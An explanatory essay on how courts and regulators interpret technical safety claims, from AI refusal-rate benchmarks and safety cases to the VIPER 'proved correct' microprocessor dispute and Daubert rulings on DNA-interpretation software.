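# How technical safety claims are read by courts and regulators

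## What a technical safety claim says and what a legal standard of proof asks

A technical safety claim is a statement that a named system has a named property under stated conditions, backed by stated evidence. Chip designers make such claims about circuits, carmakers about braking software, and AI developers about models, the trained programs behind chatbots and similar products. Engineers mostly write them for other engineers, who know what the words leave out. Judges and regulators also read them, often after something has gone wrong, to help decide whether a company owes somebody money, broke a rule or misled its customers, which are not questions the engineers were trying to answer. The law has its own terms for how sure a decision-maker must be and for who loses when nobody can be sure. Engineers and lawyers both use words such as "proved", "validated" and "robust", but with different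 meanings.

AI developers publish claims such as "The model refuses 99% of harmful requests on test set B" (an invented example). A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to help. A test set is a fixed list of requests that the developer gives the model to count its refusals. The claim is short and fairly honest, but a court might still need several days of expert evidence to establish what it means.

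### The parts of the claim

A safety claim about "the model" has to specify one version of one system. Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the manual that US federal judges consult on scientific evidence, cite an estimate that Google adjusts its search algorithms 500 to 600 times a year. They suggest that a court might look beyond the testing phase to how a system performed at the moment in dispute. If the developer tested a March version and the user talked to a June version, someone has to show that the changes made no difference before the 99% can be applied to the June version.

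The claimed property, "refuses harmful requests", depends on which replies are counted as harmful. When there are thousands of replies, another AI model usually decides this by following written instructions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much the choice of scorer affects the results. They took five public safety tests, each with its own requests and scorer, and ran every set of requests under every scorer for 13 open-source models. Each model answered each request once, so all five scorers judged identical text. On the requests from a test named ForbiddenQuestions, that test's own scorer rated 97% of the replies unsafe, while the other four rated about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer is an outlier because it treats almost any answer as unsafe, but even without it the figures range from 12% to 45%.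 Across the whole study, changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the requests did, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this finding suggestive because their sample was small.

Some properties have no right answer to score a system against. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) works through the example of an AI system that reviews tenders. The evaluation used 200 synthetic bids and compared how well the AI agreed with human reviewers with how well the reviewers agreed with each other. The results support a claim about agreement, and a reader who takes them as a claim about correctness is assuming something the evaluation didn't measure.

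"On test set B" gives the operating conditions, or at least points to them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists the conditions needed to infer a model's behaviour in use from its behaviour in a test. The sample must be large enough to separate a real difference from noise. The test requests must resemble what people send in practice. And a pass must reflect a general trait of the model rather than familiarity with those particular requests. When the second condition isn't met, the resulting errors can look absurd to outsiders. Baker and Hobart describe how a system trained to spot tanks in night-time footage might mistake an air-conditioning unit on a wall for a tank.

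Suppose the model refused 495 of the 500 requests in test set B. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 97.7% to 99.6%. This interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for a bad scorer, an outdated model version or unrepresentative requests. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a weather forecaster to separate two numbers that people often confuse. The forecaster predicts sun, and the record shows that such predictions are right 95% of the time. That 95% describes the reliability of the forecaster's method, not the weather. Similarly, the 99% refusal rate is part of the safety claim, and the confidence the claim deserves is a separate number, which the developer may never have worked out.

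High confidence in a safety case's conclusion is hard to reach. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of one with only seven components. To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in every component, because the doubts add up. They assumed that the components were independent and that the argument needed all of them. An argument with several separate routes to its conclusion might need less confidence in each component.

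### What the law asks

A court handles evidence in two stages. The judge first decides whether a piece of evidence may be heard at all (admissibility), and the judge or jury then decides how much it counts (weight). In US federal courts, if the other side objects, the party offering an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods reliably applied. Lawyers call this the Daubert standard, after a 1993 case. According to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a 2023 amendment made clear that the judge should also check that the expert does not overstate what the method can show. So an engineer might well be allowed to tell a jury that a model scored "99% on test set B" but not that the model is therefore safe. The same chapter warns against the common mistake of admitting doubtful expert evidence and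 leaving its reliability to the jury as a matter of weight.

The party with the burden of proof must establish a fact and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In most lawsuits, that party is the person suing. A presumption can lighten the burden by treating a fact as true until the other side brings evidence against it. Many courts presume, for instance, that a correctly addressed and posted letter arrived. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane proposes presumptions for AI, including that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour. A developer could rebut these presumptions with, for example, independent tests on a representative sample of actual uses. No court has to follow this proposal. In our example, Rane's rule would require the developer to explain why test set B is representative, whereas without that rule the person suing may have to show that it isn't.

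The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be. In *Addington v. Texas*, Chief Justice Burger (1979) explained for the US Supreme Court that these standards divide the risk of a wrong decision between the parties and mark how much the decision matters. In an ordinary dispute over money, the plaintiff must show that a fact is more likely than not. This standard, called the preponderance of the evidence in the US and the balance of probabilities in England, splits the risk of error about evenly. In a criminal trial, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and so bears almost all of the risk. Some US jurisdictions require an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, for accusations of fraud, because a wrong finding harms the defendant's reputation as well as their finances. Burger admitted that nobody had directly studied how jurors understand the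 differences between these standards.

In *Addington*, Texas wanted to confine a man indefinitely in a mental hospital, and the jury had to decide, with the help of psychiatrists, whether he needed confinement for his own or other people's protection. The Court held that "more likely than not" was too weak a standard for so serious a step. It also declined to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, partly because that standard suits "specific, knowable facts", such as whether the accused committed the act, and predictions of dangerousness rarely reach that level of certainty. A claim about how an AI model will behave next month is similar, because it is also a prediction that experts draw from limited observation.

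None of these standards has an official percentage, though "more likely than not" seems close to 51%. Comparing that with a 99% safety figure is a mistake, because the 99% is a share of replies to a list of requests. The standard of proof concerns how convinced someone must be of one disputed fact, which may have little to do with that list.

Regulators often have to establish a different fact, such as whether a company did what a rule required. A company can follow the rule and still have a dangerous product, or break it with a safe one. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to use standardised protocols to evaluate general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. They object that such rules seldom specify what counts as valid evidence, which leaves developers wide discretion over requests, scorers and thresholds. An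 agency that polices advertising instead asks what the audience took a statement to mean and whether that was misleading.

### One figure, three legal questions

Suppose a woman sues the developer, whose website carries the 99% figure. She says the model gave her dangerous fasting instructions that it should have refused to give, and that following them put her in hospital. A court might have to decide whether a failure of the model harmed her, whether the company acted with reasonable care, and whether its advertising was true. The figure alone would not be enough to answer any of these questions.

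A log of the conversation would make the 1% failure rate almost irrelevant to the claim of harm, because the log would show whether the model gave the instructions. The plaintiff would still have to prove causation. Courts in cases about toxic substances divide this into general causation (can this substance do this kind of harm?) and specific causation (did it harm this plaintiff?), and both questions apply here. Test set B helps answer neither, since a count of refusals doesn't measure what happens to people after the model answers.

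If the log is missing, the company may argue that the model probably didn't fail, because it failed on only one test request in a hundred. But the court needs the failure rate among people who were hospitalized and blame the model. Suppose a million people made requests like the plaintiff's and the test rate held in real use. The model would have answered about 10,000 of them, and the people who sue will come mostly from those 10,000.

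Courts are also wary of such arithmetic in the other direction. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver said that a bus she could not identify had forced her into a parked car. Only one company had a franchise to run buses on that street. The highest court of Massachusetts held that this was not enough to find against the company, even if the odds favoured her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* treats puzzles about "naked statistical evidence" as a key challenge to the view that probability theory can model legal proof. Philosophers disagree about why bare statistics seem insufficient, and some doubt that the reluctance to rely on them is rational. A developer or plaintiff who relies on a rate alone is still likely to meet that reluctance in court.

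Whether the company took reasonable care depends on its conduct. Rane would have courts ask what the developer knew about the system's tendencies and what it should have known. The 99% figure helps the company a little because it shows that somebody ran a test, but it may also hurt because the same test recorded five failures. If all five involved fasting and the company released the model unchanged, the test becomes evidence of what the company knew. Rane argues that developers are best placed to foresee harmful behaviour and currently have the least incentive to look for it. Asking only what the company knew would weaken that incentive further by rewarding companies for not testing. Asking what it should have known partly corrects this, though it leaves experts to argue over which tests a careful developer would have run. A company with a 90% refusal rate that warned its users, watched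 for trouble and fixed what it found may have taken more care than one with 99% that did none of this.

The advertisement is more likely to mislead if it says "refuses 99% of harmful requests" and leaves out "on test set B", because most readers would probably take the shorter claim to be about their own use of the product. Even the full claim could mislead if the company tried five scorers and published only the most flattering result, although the number would be correct.

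### How the meaning gets lost

Sociologists of science have long studied courts as places where people remake scientific claims for legal purposes. Watson and Nave, in *Perspicuous sites for justice*, review the work of Michael Lynch, who with three colleagues traced how DNA profiling came to be treated as nearly perfect evidence despite well-documented weaknesses. Scientists and lawyers fought over the technique in journals, courtrooms and advisory boards until the courts set most of the doubts aside. Even then, a match between two samples did not establish guilt; the prosecution had to fit it into an account connecting the stain to the crime. Watson and Nave quote Stacy Burns's remark that science, once in court, is subject to "house rules". Some remaking is therefore normal and even necessary, but four kinds tend to do damage when the claims are about safety.

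A technical safety claim can lose its conditions as people repeat it, even if nobody lies. A press officer shortens the claim, a lawyer quotes the press release, and a judge quotes the lawyer. By then the claim no longer states the version tested or the test set, and it probably never named the scorer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell want developers to publish the full scoring set-up with every score, including the scorer's version, its instructions and the threshold for "unsafe". Few judges would read all of this, but an opposing expert could.

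People also read an average as a statement about one case. Suppose that 20 of the 500 requests in test set B concern fasting and that all five failures are among them. The model then refuses 99% of harmful requests overall but only 75% of requests like the plaintiff's. An average can also hide differences in measurement quality between the categories it combines. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the tests' rankings of the 13 models agreed closely on fraud (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on privacy (0.29).

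Readers mistake "no fault found" for "no fault" when they forget how many faults the test could have caught. Kaur shows how to calculate this with a test of 520 requests that finds no harmful reply. If the model fails once in 1,000 requests, the probability of a clean result is about 59%. If it fails once in 2,000, the probability is about 77%. Since a clean result is likely either way, it barely helps anyone decide between the two rates. But if the two possible rates are one failure in 100 and one in 200, a clean result is about 14 times more probable under the lower rate, which is strong evidence for it. It would therefore be wrong to dismiss every clean test, but Kaur's point is that a test of a given size can provide evidence about common failures and almost none about rare ones, which include many of the catastrophes that worry regulators most. The calculation also assumes that the requests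 are roughly independent, which 520 variations on a few themes would not be.

The burden of proof can also fall on a different party, often without anyone saying so. A developer who must present a safety case to a regulator has to show that the system is acceptably safe, so a missing test counts against the developer. In a lawsuit, the injured user generally has to show that something went wrong, so the same missing test counts against the user. An argument written for one setting can therefore fail in the other. "There is no evidence that the model is unsafe" may be a fair answer to a plaintiff who has brought none, but giving it to a regulator who asked for evidence of safety leaves the regulator to prove the system unsafe, when the developer was supposed to show that it was safe.

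## "Proved correct": the VIPER microprocessor and the first lawsuit over mathematical proof

A test covers only the cases that someone runs. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers (numbers written as 32 ones and zeros) has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and checking them all at a billion pairs a second would take almost 600 years. A mathematical proof can cover all of them at once, much as school algebra shows that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² without trying any numbers. Engineers call this use of proof formal verification.

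Formal verification starts with a specification, a mathematical statement of what the system should do, such as "the output is the sum of the inputs". Engineers also write a model, which describes the design mathematically, for instance as logic gates (small circuits that compute "and", "or" and "not") connected by wires. They then prove that the specification allows everything the model does. "Correct" means only that the model satisfies the specification. If the specification omits what should happen when a sum is too big for 32 bits, the circuit can do anything in that case and still be correct.

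In the late 1980s the UK Ministry of Defence marketed the VIPER microprocessor with the claim that its design had been mathematically proved correct. One of the companies that licensed the technology later sued.

### The chip and its four descriptions

John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed VIPER (verifiable integrated processor for enhanced reliability) at the ministry's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE) in Malvern. They meant it for systems such as aircraft and nuclear reactors. Cullyer objected in *Hardware integrity* that manufacturers documented ordinary chips imprecisely and changed the chips' internal design while still selling them. VIPER's designers kept it simple and made it stop if it detected an error. Official interest in proof was also growing. Donald MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), a sociologist's account of the affair, notes that in 1986 a Cabinet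 Office advisory council suggested that proof should eventually be mandatory for any system whose failure could kill more than ten people.

The team could not directly prove that the gates met the specification, so it described VIPER at four levels and planned to link them. The top-level specification defines how each instruction changes the contents of the memory and registers. The major-state machine breaks an instruction into steps, such as fetching it and reading memory. The block model shows the main components, including the arithmetic unit, and their connections. The gate-level design is the one manufacturers turned into chips.

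RSRE hired Avra Cohn at Cambridge to construct the upper proofs with HOL, a theorem prover (a program that carries out and checks every logical step). NASA commissioned an outside review from Computational Logic, a Texas firm. *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) examined the links one at a time.

| Link | Work done | Result |
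|---|---|---|
| Top level to major-state machine | Cullyer's hand proof, then Cohn's proof in HOL of over a million steps | Proved by machine, after corrections |
| Top level to block model | Cohn's derivation in HOL of what the block model does for each type of instruction | Unfinished: no proof that this matches the top level |
| Block model to gates | RSRE's simulation with more than 6,000 input patterns | No proof that the patterns covered every case |

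The first row shows why RSRE wanted machine proofs. Cullyer had given a hand proof that the major-state machine was correct, but Cohn found blatant errors in the machine. For example, the check for illegal instructions looked at the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. Her corrected proof still established little about the chip. Both descriptions represented the arithmetic unit by the same expression, so the proof did not have to cover how the unit worked. She then tried to link the top level directly to the block model, which left the one finished machine proof unconnected to the rest of the chain.

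RSRE checked the gates with a method that Pygott called intelligent exhaustion. An "and" gate outputs 0 whenever either input is 0, so a single simulation with one input set to 0 and the other marked "unknown" covers two cases. This can be as good as trying every input, provided that the patterns cover them all. The method works poorly for arithmetic, so RSRE split the 32-bit arithmetic unit into eight slices, checked those, and relied on ordinary engineering argument for the whole. The simulations also used a different language from the proofs, and only an informal translation connected the two.

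Brock and Hunt concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified". They accepted that it had been extensively simulated and informally checked, which is verification in the traditional engineering sense, and they admired the attempt at formal verification. According to MacKenzie, Cullyer had written "agreed" repeatedly in the margins of a draft, and Kershaw conceded in a foreword to the report that the upper proof was incomplete. These concessions support a verdict that a sceptic might otherwise discount, because Brock and Hunt's firm was developing a verified processor of its own. Kershaw added that RSRE had since used a better tool to recheck most of the gate-level design of a newer version, and that the team remained confident in the chip because of careful informal argument, simulation and testing.

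### Testing the claim premise by premise

A buyer can rely on the claim "this chip is proved correct" only if the specification describes what users need, the model matches the silicon, someone has proved every link between the specification and the model, and the proof tool is sound. Cohn, who had done the machine proofs, gave the most careful criticism of these premises in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989). She praised the designers and defended verification research, but objected to unqualified use of the word "verified".

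Cohn pointed out that logic cannot check whether a specification captures what its writers intended. VIPER's top-level specification left out what happens when an operator resets the machine or when the memory fails to respond in time. Stopping properly after a memory failure was one of VIPER's selling points as a safety chip, but even a complete proof down to the gates would not have shown that it did so. Brock and Hunt found that the specification also never mentioned negative numbers, so a programmer could not use it to prove that a program added them correctly.

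Engineers also cannot prove by logic that a chip matches its model, because a chip is a physical object that they can only observe and measure. Cohn found minor errors in the top two descriptions that did not appear in the manufactured chips. This weakened the case for the proof, because if errors in the model don't reach the chip, properties proved about the model may not reach it either. The manufacturers had apparently worked from different design documents, and they were already building chips when the Cambridge work began. Cohn also had to translate a diagram into logic, and she initially swapped the names of two lines and derived plausible results from the wrong circuit before she noticed.

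The third premise, that someone had proved every link, was simply untrue in 1989, though more research could have made it true.

The soundness of the proof tool, HOL, was probably the least of the problems. *Michael John Caldwell Gordon (FRS 1994)* (Paulson, 2018), a memoir of HOL's creator, explains the safeguard HOL inherited from an earlier prover, LCF. The program can create a theorem only by applying the rules of the logic, so a mistake in the rest of the code should not produce a false one. A fault in the code for the rules, the operating system or the computer still could. Cohn suggested a standard format for proofs so that a second laboratory could check them with its own software.

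She also noted that her own results held if nobody reset the machine during an instruction and the time-out never triggered. A formal theorem includes such conditions in its "if" part, but Cohn worried that advertising would leave them out.

### The dispute

The advertising left out the caveats. RSRE and Charter Technologies, a small firm in Worcester, both promoted VIPER as the first commercial microprocessor with "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Another firm stated in a leaflet that the gate-level design "has been proven to conform" to the specification. Cohn wrote that this "could be called a false claim". RSRE had made clear in its own technical account, at the end of 1986, that part of the proof was still under construction.

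Around the start of 1988 the ministry licensed Charter to sell VIPER's software tools. Sales were poor, partly for reasons unrelated to proof. MacKenzie reports that customers preferred familiar chips, even ones with known bugs, and that VIPER was too slow and simple for many uses. Cohn's critical findings reached RSRE in May 1988, but Charter said it did not see them until mid-1989. By July 1990 Teknis, an Australian company building railway-crossing controls around VIPER, was threatening to sue the ministry and Charter. Computer Weekly reported the story, and Windley (1990) circulated it to HOL users under the heading *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. The ministry told the magazine that the dispute was "a matter of interpretation of the words".

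Charter sued the ministry in the High Court in January 1991. It alleged negligent misrepresentation, which in English law is roughly a careless false statement that someone relies on to their loss. According to The Independent, reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991), Charter said the design had not been proven and the company had wasted money, staff and time as a result. The ministry denied the allegations and required Charter to put up £75,000 as security for legal costs.

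On 23 May 1991 Kenneth Carlisle, a junior defence minister, answered parliamentary questions from the MP Tam Dalyell and acknowledged a "debate among theoreticians" about how far VIPER was "proved" in a formal mathematical sense (Hansard, 1991). He said that this should not undermine the achievement, because RSRE had verified the chip "by the best methods available" and nobody had found an error in the design. This was a reasonable defence of the chip, but Charter's complaint was about the word "proved". Brock and Hunt might also have disputed "best methods", since their firm had used one logic and one prover for its own processor from the gate level up.

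Charter had stopped trading on 2 May, before Carlisle answered. Its managing director, Digby Dyke, blamed losses on VIPER and the ministry's refusal to renew unrelated contracts. The company dropped the action and went into liquidation, so no court ruled on the claim. Hansard records that when Dalyell asked again in June, the minister had "nothing to add".

MacKenzie writes that the judges would have had to decide what counts as mathematical proof. They might have managed without a general definition, because the legal questions were what the ministry had told Charter, what Charter reasonably understood, and whether this caused its losses. Charter's best evidence on meaning may have been Cohn's statement that RSRE's designers themselves took "verification" to mean complete, formal proof in an explicit logic. If Charter had relied on the Misrepresentation Act 1967 and shown that a false statement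 led it to sign the contract, the ministry would have had to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. That would have been harder because RSRE had admitted in a published paper that the proof was unfinished. The admission could also have hurt Charter, which might have read the paper before signing. The ministry could also have argued that the chip was slow and would have sold badly even with a perfect proof.

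### Why the word mattered

In 1987, MacKenzie and two colleagues predicted that a court would soon have to decide what a mathematical proof is. They reasoned that mathematicians' standards of proof have varied over time, and that these differences would become apparent once companies and regulators relied on the word "proof". The VIPER dispute involved two of these standards. In a formal proof, every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a mechanical rule. Most published proofs are less strict and convince specialists without spelling out each step.

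Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, defended VIPER using the looser standard of proof. He argued that if only theorem provers can produce proofs, then most of mathematics is unproven. He was right about mathematics, but this doesn't quite justify the claim about VIPER. An informal proof, too, must cover every case, and nobody had shown that the 6,000 simulation patterns did. The ministry had also taken the stricter view in its own rules. In April 1991, weeks before Carlisle's answer, it issued an interim standard for safety-critical software that distinguished "Formal Proof" from "Rigorous Argument" and called the second "no substitute" for the first.

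The ministry's supporters could fairly reply that no design error had been found in the chips. MacKenzie agrees, and adds that VIPER's design received unprecedented scrutiny. The gate-level simulations had caught faults in early designs that Pygott thought ordinary simulation would almost certainly miss. VIPER may well have been safer than the alternatives. But few customers were using it, so there had been few chances for a rare fault to appear. Charter had also paid for a chip it wanted to sell with a proof that would satisfy certification authorities, and the absence of known errors doesn't supply that proof.

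### Claims of proof in 2025 and 2026

Theorem provers have since become far more powerful, and AI systems now write many of the proofs. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recounts how Anthropic's model Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, in more than 13 million lines. By then, it adds, people trusted the small core program that checks each step, and the open question was whether the formal statement had the intended meaning. So the premises about missing links and unsound tools now cause much less trouble than they did for VIPER, but the other two remain. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains why better provers can't remove them. A machine can check that a formal statement matches an informal question only if someone first writes the question formally, and then that translation needs checking too.

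*Speaking to Silicon* (2026), a paper about bitcoin-mining chips, presents its theorems, checked in the prover Lean, as "the gold standard in mathematical rigor" and as "Reviewer-Proof". It says they contain no "sorry", which it explains as an unproven assumption, but in Lean "sorry" marks a gap in a proof. A theorem whose proof has no gaps can still assume that the chip behaves a certain way, and only measurement can show whether it does. The paper links to its code, where readers can look for such assumptions.

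*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) is more guarded. Its working rules came from recorded failures, including "measurements quoted beyond their scope". It also describes another group's unfinished formal proof, whose source code lists two major theorems as named axioms so that readers can see what the result assumes.

Theorem provers generally require users to write down their assumptions, either in the theorem or as axioms. A buyer or judge who asks for the exact theorem can learn much more than one who asks whether a product is "verified". The advertisement may still omit the theorem and its assumptions, as VIPER's did. For AI systems, the hardest part is likely to be writing the specification. Engineers can prove that a small neural network gives the same answer whenever its input changes by less than a stated amount, but the proof would hold even if that answer were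 wrong. Nobody has a formal definition of "harmful request", so engineers cannot prove that a chatbot refuses such requests.

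## "Reliable" and "validated": software before the rules on expert evidence

Few developers can prove anything about a whole AI system, so most offer test results and call the system "reliable" or "validated". US judges regularly rule on such claims, because an expert's testimony must be reliable to be admitted. Some of their most detailed rulings concern programs that interpret DNA from crime scenes. These programs resemble AI models in that nobody can check the calculation by hand, and much of the evidence that they work comes from their developers' own tests.

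### What judges mean by "reliable"

The older American test asks whether a method is generally accepted in its field. It comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which an appeals court in Washington rejected the results of an early lie detector, which inferred deception from blood pressure, because the method had not gained that acceptance. A judge who applies *Frye* has to find out what specialists think of the method but doesn't have to understand it. The outcome depends heavily on who counts as a specialist, since lie-detector examiners might accept a method that psychologists reject. Some states still use this test.

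In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court held that Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced *Frye* in federal courts. Judges now had to examine the expert's method themselves. The Court suggested that they consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been through peer review, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it.

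Scientists call a method valid if it shows what it is supposed to show, and reliable if it gives consistent results. Bathroom scales that always read three kilos too heavy are reliable but not valid. In a footnote in *Daubert*, the Court explained that by "evidentiary reliability" it meant trustworthiness, which for scientific evidence would rest on validity. So a lawyer who calls a method "reliable" at a Daubert hearing mostly means what a scientist would call "valid".

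*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned an engineer who judged by inspection why a tyre had failed. The Supreme Court held that the judge's duty to check reliability covers all expert testimony, not just scientific testimony, and let judges choose which *Daubert* factors fit the case. It also required experts to be as rigorous in court as specialists are in their ordinary work. An engineer who would not release a program after ten test runs should therefore not vouch for it in court on that evidence alone.

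Rule 702 requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. The rule has included the words "more likely than not" only since December 2023. Judge Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee he chairs added them because many courts had been treating the four requirements as questions of weight.

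Software engineers define reliability as the probability that a program will run without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. If failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). A program that fails once in 1,000 hours on average therefore has about a 90% chance of completing a 100-hour run and about a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-hour run.

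In law, "reliable" covers whether the underlying method is sound, which the engineering figure leaves out, but the legal term specifies no time period or number. An engineer would call a program highly reliable if it followed its specification perfectly, but a judge should exclude its output if the specification expresses a worthless theory. Conversely, an analyst might get admissible results from a program that crashes often.

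### One program, several error rates

The error rate is the *Daubert* factor that sounds most like an engineering measurement, but a single program has several error rates. Suppose an imaginary program labels recordings as fake or genuine, and its developer tests it on 10,000 recordings, 1,000 of them fake. The program misses 100 of the fakes and flags 180 of the 9,000 genuine recordings as fake. The table compares this test with two other sets of 10,000 recordings, one in which fakes are rarer and one of compressed phone recordings, which the program handles badly.

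| | Developer's test | Fakes rarer | Phone recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake and genuine recordings | 1,000 and 9,000 | 100 and 9,900 | 1,000 and 9,000 |
| Genuine recordings flagged (false positive rate) | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Fakes missed (false negative rate) | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Wrong results among flagged recordings | 17% | 69% | 51% |
| Wrong results among all recordings | 2.8% | 2.1% | 10.2% |

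When fakes are rarer, the program recognises each kind of recording as accurately as before, and its overall error rate falls. But 198 of its 288 flags are now wrong, because there are many more genuine recordings that it can wrongly flag. With the phone recordings, every figure is worse than in the developer's test.

The Supreme Court never specified which of these figures a judge should use. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Judge Bove (2026) wrote for the federal appeals court in Philadelphia that it focuses on false positives. That makes sense when a prosecutor offers the evidence, because a false positive can help convict an innocent person. If a defendant used the program to show that a recording was genuine, the court would need to know how many fakes the program misses.

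A juror who hears that the program flagged a recording will probably want to know how often such flags are wrong. Testing the program alone cannot show this, because it also depends on how common fakes are among the recordings that reach court. The best figures to demand at the admissibility stage are therefore probably the false positive and false negative rates, measured on material that resembles the exhibit. The jury then has to judge from the other evidence how likely the recording is to be fake, apart from the flag.

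### What the DNA programs compute

Forensic laboratories compare people's DNA at a set of standard locations, called loci. A person usually has two variants, or alleles, at each locus, one from each parent. A swab from a gun may hold skin cells from several people, which makes it hard to tell whose alleles are whose. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, Judge Sutton (2021), writing for the federal appeals court in Cincinnati, gives the example of five different alleles at one locus. They might have come from three people, or from four if some alleles didn't make it into the sample. Analysts used to sort mixtures by eye, and studies suggest that their knowledge of the suspect influenced their reading, often to the suspect's disadvantage.

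STRmix, from a New Zealand government institute, and TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, are programs that interpret DNA samples containing material from more than one person. They try many combinations of genetic profiles that could have produced the mixture and give more weight to those that fit the laboratory's measurements well. They then report a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the measurements if the suspect contributed to the mixture, divided by their probability if an unrelated person contributed instead.

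Daniel Gissantaner was a convicted felon, so he could not legally possess a gun. Police found a pistol in his house, in a chest that belonged to his roommate. According to the software STRmix, three people had left DNA on it, and the third had contributed 7% of the DNA, the equivalent of eight or nine cells. Gissantaner's profile matched this third contributor with a likelihood ratio of 49 million. Hunter Anderson faced a similar charge over a gun in a bag that also held his ID. The state laboratory could not say whether the DNA on the gun was his. Another program, TrueAllele, gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion.

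A likelihood ratio multiplies the odds, based on the other evidence, that the suspect's DNA is present. The ratio is not itself the probability that the DNA is present. If the other evidence supports odds of 1 to 1,000, a ratio of 100 raises them only to 1 to 10, while a ratio of 49 million raises them to 49,000 to 1. These odds concern only the presence of the DNA, which Sutton points out could have reached the gun without Gissantaner touching it. He might have shaken hands with his roommate, who later touched the gun.

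The two courts relied on very different error rates. Sutton cites a study that compared STRmix's results with the DNA of 300,000 people known not to be in a mixture. The program correctly excluded 99.1% of them and wrongly included about 2,700, mostly with low ratios. Bove cites a false positive rate of 0.005% for TrueAllele, from a 2014 study that the government's expert conducted with a Virginia laboratory. The expert put the rate for manual analysis at 2% to 6%. For a ratio as high as Anderson's, he estimated a TrueAllele error rate of about one in 146 trillion.

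Nobody can have observed that last rate directly, because 146 trillion comparisons would take 400 years at a billion a day, but such figures can be derived mathematically from likelihood ratios. If the program's model is right, the average ratio among people who did not contribute is exactly 1. At most one non-contributor in x can then have a ratio of x or higher, because otherwise the average would exceed 1. A ratio of at least 11.5 trillion would therefore arise by coincidence at most once in 11.5 trillion non-contributors, and the true rate can be lower.

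This reasoning depends on the model being right and the sample being clean. A contaminated swab or a mislabelled tube is surely more common than one in 146 trillion, so the figure can't be the probability that the whole process went wrong. Anderson argued that the error rates ignored operator mistakes and faults in the code. Bove replied that testing could expose both kinds of error, and that the defence had offered little more than speculation that they existed. This is a fair answer on admissibility, but a jury could still badly misread a number that accounts only for coincidental matches.

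### What "validated" covers

To validate a DNA program, forensic scientists mix DNA from known people, run the program, and check that it gives high ratios to the contributors and low ones to everyone else. The developer does this first, and then each laboratory tests its own copy, a step called internal validation. A working group associated with the FBI published guidelines for these tests in 2015, and a national standard followed in 2020.

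Software engineers divide the work differently, into verification and validation. Verification checks that a program does what its specification says, as with VIPER, and validation checks that the finished program meets its users' needs. In safety-critical work, engineers typically trace each written requirement through to the code and to a test, inspect the code and record its faults, often with reviewers from outside the development team. Forensic validation can skip most of this because it tests the program without examining its code. It can show that the program performs badly on ordinary mixtures, but it may well miss a fault that appears only with unusual settings. Inspecting the code might find that fault, but it wouldn't show whether the program's assumptions about DNA are true.

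The trial judge in *Gissantaner* excluded the STRmix result, mainly because the Michigan laboratory hadn't shown that it had validated the program on samples with so little DNA from one person. The appeals court reversed her because the laboratory had done so. Gissantaner's alleged share was 7% of the mixture and 49 picograms (trillionths of a gram). The laboratory had tested mixtures with shares down to 3.2%, and one real case sample in which the smallest contributor had left only 10 picograms. It had not reported the likelihood ratios or false positive rates from the tests most like his case. Sutton considered this a matter for the jury, but the fake-recording example suggests that a judge should ask for these figures first.

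Sutton also found it puzzling to trust STRmix's estimate that the share was 7% but distrust its results for 7% samples. This is a reasonable point, but a program could estimate shares well and still overstate the likelihood ratios when the share is small.

Criminal Legal News reports a different outcome in *United States v. Ortiz*, where an analyst decided that a sample contained DNA from five people. Nobody had validated STRmix for six or more, and in one study analysts had failed every time to recognise mixtures of that size. The defence expert, Dan Krane, showed good reason to think that the sample came from at least six people, and the court excluded the result. STRmix was validated software in both *Ortiz* and *Gissantaner*, but that did not establish that it was reliable for Ortiz's sample.

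Neither appeals court required validation by outsiders. At least two of the more than 50 peer-reviewed articles on STRmix were written by people unconnected with its development. For TrueAllele, the government presented 42 validation studies. Eight were peer-reviewed, and the government's own expert had helped write seven of those. Both judges held that anonymous peer review provides enough independence. However, reviewers usually judge a paper by reading it, without running the program. NIST, the US standards institute, noted in 2024 that too little data was public to assess such software independently. Bove answered that additional external review had never been the deciding factor in whether a method was reliable under *Daubert*.

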